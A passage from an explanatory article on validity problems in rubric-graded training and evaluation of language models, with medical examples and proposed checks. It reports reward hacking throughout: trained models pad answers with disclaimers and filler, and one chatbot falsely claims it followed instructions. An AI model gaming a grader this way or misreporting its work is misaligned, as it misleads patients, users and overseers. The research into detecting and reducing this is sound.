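| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

(Some changes differ slightly from the rounded ratings.)

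The result was weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, a majority of the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 57% when they didn't. Ratings also fell less when the model was trained with a stronger judge. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

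### What the rubrics rewarded

A language model sorted all 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions by what the judge has to check. The table shows each type's share of the total weight, its share in HealthBench, and how much of the training rubrics' weight the model's answers earned before and after training.

| What the criterion checks | Weight, training rubrics | Weight, HealthBench | Met before | Met after |
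|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 31.6% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 8.6% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Freedom from false claims | 3.6% | 7.8% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
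| Avoidance of something unwanted | 5.0% | 14.7% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The model improved most on safety disclaimers, which it can add to almost any medical answer, and less on specific statements, which require the right fact.

Presence-based criteria can be substantive. About half the weight is for specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer that claims the opposite gets no points for that criterion. But the criterion doesn't penalise other errors, so the model can add ten other claims without losing a point.

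Someone writing a rubric can read a good answer and list what it contains, but has no comparable document listing the ways an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

Gunjal and colleagues encountered this difficulty when they included pitfalls, their term for criteria about common or dangerous errors. A model trained with pitfalls and one trained without them both scored 37.2% on a set of HealthBench questions. The team suggests that language models are bad at writing pitfalls because the task requires anticipating how the trained model will fail. One of their examples, for a question about a blood disorder, is labelled as a pitfall but checks for an omission: "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection".

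The scoring rule also makes it profitable to add content. Suppose an extra sentence has a probability $p$ of earning a criterion worth $w$ points and a probability $q$ of committing a listed fault worth $v$ points. On average, it raises the score if

$$p\,w > q\,v$$

For a fault that no criterion covers, $v$ is zero, so any sentence with any chance of earning a point is worth adding. A criterion that does cover a fault can also stop affecting the advantages, once all 16 answers in a group avoid that fault. Models are then likely to pad their answers with filler to satisfy criteria about completeness, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes.

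During training, the medical model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). For absence-based criteria, the correlation with length was about zero.

However, meeting more presence-based criteria had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were wrong (−0.01). The longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims. This affects how to interpret the drop in factual correctness, because the graders' scale counts errors. One or two incorrect claims earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. An answer with three errors in 30 claims therefore rates two points lower than an answer with one error in ten, although the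 error rate is the same. Counting errors makes sense for advice to a patient, since any one of them could do harm, but the error rate may be the better measure for a reference article.

### How strong is the evidence?

No human expert compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The panel's marks on single criteria match experts' marks about as well as a second expert's do in PRBench, but that check used answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been through this training, and it did not test overall preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, where experts preferred the rubric-trained model, a jury of leading models using the experts' grading guidelines reached a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus. Judging research plans may be harder than judging medical answers, but doctors could well disagree with the panel about which answers are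 better.

The graders without a rubric were told to rate concision, among other qualities, and to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it describes the untrained model's main advantage almost exactly. All three graders preferred the untrained model, which could reflect a real loss of quality after training or the graders' shared instructions. A comparison with a neutral prompt, or with answers cut to equal length, would help separate these explanations.

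The explanation based on missing faults is also unproven, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with more absence-based weight. The HealthBench comparison used the same trained model on new questions, so it doesn't show what would happen after training on a more balanced rubric. They also ran each configuration only once and acknowledge that they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

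Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar failure with newer models. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated it with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On difficult HealthBench questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

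Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a fixed bias would shift every score by the same amount, so it couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change with the style of the answers could still produce that pattern. The study is only partly independent of the earlier one, because it comes largely from Scale AI and uses the same weak judge and rubric collection. Like the earlier study, it has only one run per condition. Because both judges used a rubric, it supports the finding about weak judges but not the one about faults missing from the rubric.

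*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds that models trained to satisfy a rubric can score higher while giving worse answers. Its experiments cover medicine, science, writing and dialogue, and use different judge models for training and evaluation. The main comparison includes three runs of every trained method, each with a different random seed, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one run.

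Training on a rubric does not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using about seven expert-checked criteria per prompt. On 81 new prompts, the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30, while the average length fell by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) also reports that training on experts' rubrics improved instruction following and the work of AI agents, and that the gains carried over to other tasks.

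The type of task may explain much of the difference. When someone asks for a summary in a certain form, their instructions state most of what a good answer needs, and extra material can easily violate them. People who ask medical questions rarely specify what the answer should leave out. Unless the rubric does, training does little to keep the model from adding material.

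## How can a rubric's loss of validity be found and reduced?

Developers can check a rubric for faults before using it to rank or train a model. Some checks need only the rubric's text, while others apply the rubric to answers whose strengths or errors the developer already knows.

### Measures that need only the rubric

Aich and colleagues, at the AI company Snorkel, adapted several measures from educational testing. The oldest is the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether each criterion is essential to the task. If $n_e$ of them say that it is, then

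$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 when the whole panel votes for a criterion, 0 when half does, and −1 when nobody does. Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6. The table shows invented votes by five pharmacists on the warfarin rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Votes for "essential" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an interaction | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Mentions INR monitoring | 3 | 5 | 1.0 |
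| Lists signs of bleeding | 2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Advises contacting the prescriber | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Uses headings and a disclaimer | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |

The mean ratio is 0.44. Deleting the criterion on headings raises it to 0.80, but Answer B, which tells the patient to take more warfarin, still earns all nine remaining points. The pharmacists vote only on the criteria they are given, so the ratio can help identify an unnecessary criterion but not a missing one.

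To detect gaps, Aich and colleagues start from the task instead of the rubric. Their panel lists the objectives of the task and gives each a weight, and these weights form a distribution $W$. The panel then rates how well each criterion addresses each objective, which shows how the rubric actually divides its points, a second distribution $A$. The measure is

$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \text{JSD}(W \,\|\, A)$$

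JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose the panel gives equal weight to explaining the danger and to planning safe care, but every criterion is about the danger. Representativeness is then 0.69, so a rubric that leaves out half of what the panel considers important can still get a score that looks acceptable.

The team measures "contamination", the share of points assigned to criteria on topics that are background or irrelevant to the task. In the warfarin rubric, at most the one point for headings would count. A false statement can satisfy "Mentions an interaction", but that criterion does not count as contamination because it is about a core topic.

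Another measure, failure score retention, is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. A criterion is core if its content validity ratio is above 0. In the warfarin rubric, the value is 0.90, because all five pharmacists consider contacting the prescriber essential but it is worth only one point in ten. Across 60 expert-written rubrics, the average was 0.95. This is partly due to the number of criteria, since a rubric with 20 equally weighted core criteria cannot have a value below 0.95. A high value shows that an answer can have a serious failure and still get a high weighted score, but it doesn't show that the rubric's author chose the weights badly.

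### Weights that run backwards

Aich and colleagues also checked whether experts give more points to more essential criteria. They used a rank correlation between the weights and the content validity ratios, which is 1 if both put the criteria in the same order and negative if they tend towards opposite orders. For the warfarin rubric it is 0.25. The expert-written rubrics averaged 0.195, and the 10 out of 48 with backwards weights are those with a correlation below zero, however slight. (The team left out the other 12 because the panel had given every criterion the same ratio.)

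A panel of five can produce only six different ratios, so many criteria tie and a single vote can change their order. Some of the ten may be close calls.

GPT-5.5 also played all five experts on the panel. For a review of how ambulance crews had handled heart attacks, its roles included a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist. The five votes were not independent, because the model's mistakes could affect all of them. The main effects of deliberately damaging the rubrics reappeared when the team repeated part of the work with two Claude models and a Gemini model, so those effects do not depend on GPT-5.5. But no human panel voted, and a developer who wants to know whether the weights are wrong should ask people who do the job.

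### Nine ways to damage a rubric

To explain what a low score on these measures means, Aich and colleagues sorted the ways rubrics fail. They collected 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, had a language model propose categories, and revised the categories over four rounds. The examples below are invented.

| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The mark depends on the grader's taste | "Gives appropriate advice" |
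| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact that the rubric leaves out | "States the correct INR target" |
| Non-atomic | One mark covers several requirements | "Names the danger, the test and the symptoms" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing covers a requirement of the task | No criterion on the direction of the interaction |
| Rigid | Only one of several good solutions counts | "Recommends an INR test on day four" |
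| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Mentions INR tests" and "refers to INR monitoring" |
| Hackable | Padding is enough to earn the points | "Lists at least ten side effects" |
| Misaligned | The criterion grades something nobody asked for | "Explains how warfarin was discovered" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh a core one | Five points for headings, one for the correct direction |

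The first three faults make graders disagree, and the other six affect what the score measures. Fixing a fault in one group can cause a fault in the other. The taxonomy accepts a concrete checklist or a measurable threshold, such as a word count, as a fix for subjective language, but its main examples of hackable criteria are counts of items and citations. A rubric author who replaces "thorough" with "at least ten" may get graders to agree on a less valid score.

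Aich and colleagues then damaged rubrics on purpose to test whether the measures would respond. They took 30 rubrics from GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and 30 from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. For each of the first eight failures, a Claude model damaged half of the criteria in every rubric, which gave 480 variants. Another 240 variants, from 15 of the rubrics, had a quarter or three quarters of their criteria damaged.

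Hackable criteria had the clearest effect. When half of the criteria rewarded keywords, length or the mention of a term, the mean content validity ratio fell by about 0.7. The simulated experts evidently noticed that such criteria were not essential. Deleting half of the criteria lowered representativeness only slightly. Contamination, the measure for irrelevant content, did not change significantly under any of the eight failures, so this experiment gives no reason to rely on it.

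A simple statistical classifier using 17 measures identified the injected failure in 75.0% of the 480 variants, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the failure after reading the rubric, was right in 56.7% of cases. The comparison favoured the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples and was given the difference between each damaged rubric and the undamaged original. Claude saw only the rubric, and it also had to recognise 60 undamaged rubrics, which it did only 18% of the time. A developer with a new rubric has no undamaged original, so the 75.0% does not show how well the measures would diagnose it. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing a new rubric this way would need norms from many other rubrics.

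Some of the measures can also be manipulated. When the team merged pairs of criteria, the criteria's average relevance rose because each merged criterion touched on more of the task. A program that generates rubrics to maximise average relevance would learn to write long, compound criteria that are hard to mark.

### Do known experts outscore known novices?

A developer could copy the medical educators' test by asking pharmacists and first-year students to answer the warfarin question, and checking that the pharmacists score higher. *Rubricon* describes a cheaper test that uses a stronger and a weaker language model instead of people. For each criterion $c$, it calculates an edge:

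$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the stronger model} - \text{pass rate of the weaker model}$$

The method uses five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker one, and a judge marks each criterion three times. Suppose the stronger model's answers meet "states that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin" 90% of the time and the weaker model's answers 40% of the time. The difference, called the edge, is 0.50, so the criterion separates the models in the expected direction. If 60% of the stronger model's answers have headings and 80% of the weaker model's do, the edge for headings is −0.20. *Rubricon* removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, so it would remove the one for headings.

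This test would keep the criterion on headings if the stronger model happened to use more headings. The two groups should therefore differ as little as possible except in expertise, which is hard to arrange with models and not much easier with people.

*Rubricon* also automates part of Sadler's test for whether a set of criteria covers enough. One model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion, and a second model, given the task but not the rubric, checks for what the answer still lacks. Another model call turns any relevant gap into a new criterion. The search misses any gap that the second model fails to detect.

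The finished rubrics agreed with expert-written ones about 9% more closely than the best competing method's rubrics did. This is good evidence that the method imitates expert rubrics well, but if the expert rubrics leave something out, a generated rubric can omit it too without lowering its score.

### Does the score track blind expert preference?

In another test, experts choose the better of two answers without seeing the rubric, its scores or the names of the models. The developer then counts how often the rubric gives the preferred answer a higher score. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 100 pairs and a result of 75%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so two rubrics that reach 72% and 78% may be equally good.

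The treatment of ties can also change the result. *Rubricon* counts only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10, because smaller gaps may come from the judge's inconsistency. That is reasonable, but a rubric that scores most pairs nearly equally could then look accurate on the few that remain, so developers should report how many pairs the rule excludes.

A rubric can do well on this test for the wrong reasons. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a small model to write rubrics, rewarding it whenever a rubric led a judge to score the preferred answer higher. The model's rubrics became better at predicting preferences but less like the rubrics that experts write. In another experiment, they trained a chatbot using the most accurate of the competing pairwise scoring models as the reward. The chatbot learned to claim that it had followed its instructions,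 and it did worse on IFEval, a test of instruction following, than before training. Liu and Wang conclude that predicting preferences, agreeing with expert rubrics and being useful in training are different properties that need separate tests.

### Does a planted error cost marks?

A rubric can be tested by planting a serious error in an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. If the answer loses no marks, the rubric has no working criterion for that error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the medical test sets HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. OpenAI's model o3 wrote the answers, and another model planted errors of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a missed danger sign. This second model did not have the rubric, so it could not deliberately pick errors the rubric would miss.

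Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

On all three test sets, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the altered one. Farrow and colleagues summarise each test set in one number:

$$\text{AUROC} = \text{share of pairs the original wins} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of ties}$$

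A rubric scores 1 if it always ranks the original answer above the one with the error, and 0.5 if it does not separate them. HealthBench scored highest, at 0.599. By the formula, the original won about 20 percentage points more of the pairs than the answer with the error. HealthBench Professional scored close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench, so its criteria are less likely to cover the fact that the error changed.

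The HealthBench rubrics favoured the original in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians agreed strongly that these errors could change treatment. Two other judge models produced the same overall pattern, which suggests that the missed errors were due more to the criteria than to the judge.

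Farrow and colleagues did not verify that the original answers were free of errors, and planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own. Some ties were also not failures of the rubric, since in about a fifth of the reviews, reviewers judged that the error would not have changed the patient's care. But these limits can hardly explain why ties were so common even for dangerous doses.

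### Using planted errors to repair the rubric

When a rubric doesn't penalize a planted error, its author can also see what to add. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from software testing, where engineers insert bugs into a program to see whether their tests catch them. The team compared 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and extracted 201 reusable ways to spoil an answer. For a new task, the method spoils a reference answer in several of these ways. It then revises the rubric if a defect lowers the score by fewer than 8 points out of 100 and lowers no single criterion by 2 points or more. It keeps the revision only if the defects then lower the score by more than before.

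One task asks for a tahini recipe. The spoiled version of the recipe falsely claims that toasting removes the oils from sesame seeds. The first rubric checked the ingredients and the steps, and both the original and the spoiled version scored 100. After the method added a criterion against false claims about tahini, the original still scored 100 and the spoiled version scored 87.5. Part of that drop was accidental, because it came from a revised criterion about quantities, which the false claim did not affect.

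A test of the method used two judge models and 703 pairs of answers with known preferences. The method's rubrics picked the preferred answer 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the best rival method. Several methods scored well below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, which suggests that ties counted as errors. This may explain why both figures look low for a choice between two answers.

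The team used one of the judges to test how much the planted defects contributed. Accuracy was 47.9% with the initial rubrics. It fell to 45.4% when a model revised them without feedback from planted defects, and rose to 51.8% with the full method. Asking a model to improve a rubric without such feedback may therefore make it worse, while a list of errors that the rubric failed to catch gives the model specific problems to fix. The method requires many extra model calls per task, but the developer runs it only once per rubric.

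### Criteria that state the correct claim

The best-supported remedy is to write the correct fact into the criterion, as in "states that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin", so that the grader needs less medical knowledge.

Farrow and colleagues tested this on 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. They compared one generic rubric for all questions, rubrics with general criteria for each question, and rubrics with specific facts. With the generic rubric, the results depended heavily on which of three judge models marked the answers. The judges agreed more closely when the rubrics contained specific facts, so this remedy can improve both validity and agreement.

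The most specific rubrics performed better because of the facts they checked. Removing their fact-checking criteria lowered AUROC on the hardest pairs from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. These rubrics had an advantage, though, because the model that wrote them had access to the background knowledge behind the correct answers.

An expert has to supply that knowledge, which takes time, and guess which facts a future answer might get wrong. Specific criteria can also exclude other good solutions. Choosing only facts that decide the case, as key-feature checklists do in medical exams, keeps the list of criteria short.

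### More absence-based criteria

In the medical training rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, absence-based criteria carried only 8.6% of the weight. Giving faults more weight would make padding riskier.

Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of their 13 error types to a sample of HealthBench rubrics. The new criteria caught 90.6% of the invented studies, 86.4% of the cases that exaggerated the urgency and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But the test favored the new criteria, since each one named exactly the kind of error the researchers had planted.

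Under the same criteria, judges also often marked real studies as invented, especially those published after the judge's training data ended. Applying a ban on false claims depends on what the grader knows, so graders will disagree more about it than about whether an output mentions something. Rubric writers can reduce the disagreement by naming the fault, as in "tells the patient to raise her warfarin dose", but only for faults they anticipate.

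Absence-based criteria are also not enough on their own, because an empty answer contains no faults and so meets all of them. They catch some planted errors in tests, but it is not yet known whether training a model on better-balanced rubrics improves its answers. Gunjal and colleagues found no gain from adding pitfall criteria written by a model.

### Judges that can search

A judge with a search engine can check claims that neither the rubric nor the judge's training covers. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of HealthBench answers that the rubric had scored equally. Their method splits each answer into claims, turns each claim into a search query, and checks whether the results support the claim.

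The method picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors overall. It did best on invented studies, wrong doses and unfounded extra diagnoses, errors that a rubric's author can hardly list in advance.

But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flagged claims may be real errors and others may be false alarms. Until someone checks them, a developer who subtracts points for every flag risks penalizing many good answers. The results are promising enough to justify sending flagged claims to a human expert.

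Running a search for every claim takes far more computing than marking a dozen criteria. Farrow and colleagues did not test a checker that relies on a medical library, partly because of the computing it would need. Search can also make results harder to reproduce, because the same query may return different pages a month later.

### Code for values, a judge model for the rest

Language models are unreliable at counting words or checking sums, so some developers leave such work to a program. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both a program and a judge model. If a criterion concerns a value, such as a number or a date, a model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct value. The judge model marks the remaining criteria. In the warfarin example, a model could extract the day of the first INR test and a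 program could check that it falls within a week.

The extracting model is not given the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the response. The team tested the system on ordinary responses and on responses built to fool it. Some of the latter contained reasoning but no final answer, and others were deliberate attacks on the grader. The tasks were questions about images, and most of these questions had a definite answer.

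| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Wrong credit when no final answer is given | Wrong credit for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks the values | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Program checks, but the model also has the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| Model marks everything | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The program makes no difference on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only those would see no reason to use it. For answers built to deceive, it reduces wrong credit by three to four percentage points, though chance may explain some of that reduction because there were only 250 answers of each kind. The advantage disappears if the extracting model has the correct values.

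Liu and Wang let the judge choose when to write and run a short program. Their system uses small models, but on average it predicted preferences better than larger systems that compare answers in pairs. The advantage was clearest on instruction following, where many requirements can be checked by counting.

Code gives the same mark every time and costs almost nothing to run, which makes countable criteria even more attractive to rubric authors. This is a danger because a program can confirm that the answer names day five for the blood test but can't check whether the rest of the plan makes sense.

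Both teams also changed how the marks add up. Yu and colleagues give no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion, which is much like the minimum requirements that Messick and Sadler discuss. In Liu and Wang's system, meeting one more mandatory rule always outweighs any difference in quality. That works well if the rules are essential, but if one of them is a word limit, a good answer that runs one word over ranks below a dull one that complies. Because both teams made other changes at the same time, their results don't show how much these scoring rules contributed.

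### Rubrics that change during training

A model in training finds new ways to earn points, so a fixed rubric gradually becomes outdated. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) proposes writing new criteria during training. In one of its examples, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide gives nine points if the answer "mentions limewater turning milky". An answer that also includes an irrelevant remark about acids gets the same full marks as one that doesn't. The method compares pairs of the model's current answers and turns the differences into criteria for errors and useful features. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, to train a model that searches the web and writes research answers.

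Liu and Wang criticize rubrics derived from observed answers because comparing answers doesn't reveal a requirement that all of them meet or all of them violate. For example, if a model always gets the direction of the warfarin interaction wrong, comparing its answers would never produce a criterion about it. Liu and Wang therefore derive criteria from the task alone. The two approaches could complement each other, since one starts from the task's requirements and the other from the model's answers.

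A changing rubric also makes scores harder to compare. If the average score falls from 0.70 to 0.65 after a revision, the model may have become worse or the rubric may have become stricter. The developer can keep a second, fixed rubric for measuring progress and never train on it. Each revision needs extra model calls. Without an expert to review the new criteria, the rubric may also drift towards whatever the comparing model tends to rate higher.

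### More graders where judgment is needed

A developer can assign more graders to criteria on which graders disagree, instead of deleting those criteria. *Autorubric*, a software toolkit for grading with rubrics, shows where disagreement is likely. Two judge models gave 5,586 marks in all to reports by three AI research systems. They disagreed on 27.9% of the marks for criteria about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of the marks for criteria about lists and depth.

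Scoring an answer takes one model call per judge for each criterion. For a rubric with 20 criteria, one judge needs 20 calls and three judges need 60. If only five criteria require judgment, the developer can use three judges for those and one for the rest, which takes 30 calls.

If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Judge models often share their errors, so human experts are a better choice for the hardest criteria, though they are much more expensive.

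*Autorubric* also lets a judge answer "cannot assess" instead of guessing, and a developer could pass those cases to an expert. The proposal to use extra graders only for criteria that require judgment follows from the statistics of averaging, but whether it makes rubric scores more valid has not been directly tested.

### A holistic rating next to the rubric score

Finally, an expert can rate a sample of answers as a whole, and the developer can report the average rating next to the rubric score. The rating may reflect errors, interactions and unexpected merits that no criterion covers. In the surgical study by Regehr and colleagues, the examiner's global rating added information beyond the checklist. The evidence is less direct for rubrics that grade AI outputs, because in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel that reversed its preference without the rubric consisted of models.

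The expert should rate each answer before she sees the rubric or its score, so that neither influences her. Several experts should rate each answer, in different random orders. If each rating takes five minutes, three experts who each rate 200 answers need 50 hours in total. That is too long to repeat for every training run but feasible before a developer publishes a ranking or releases a model.

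The developer should report the two scores separately rather than average them. If the rubric gives Answer B a perfect score and the pharmacists give it 0.1 out of 1, the average is 0.55, which looks like an ordinary score for a mediocre answer. The separate scores show that something is wrong, and the developer can turn the pharmacists' reasons into the rubric's next criterion.
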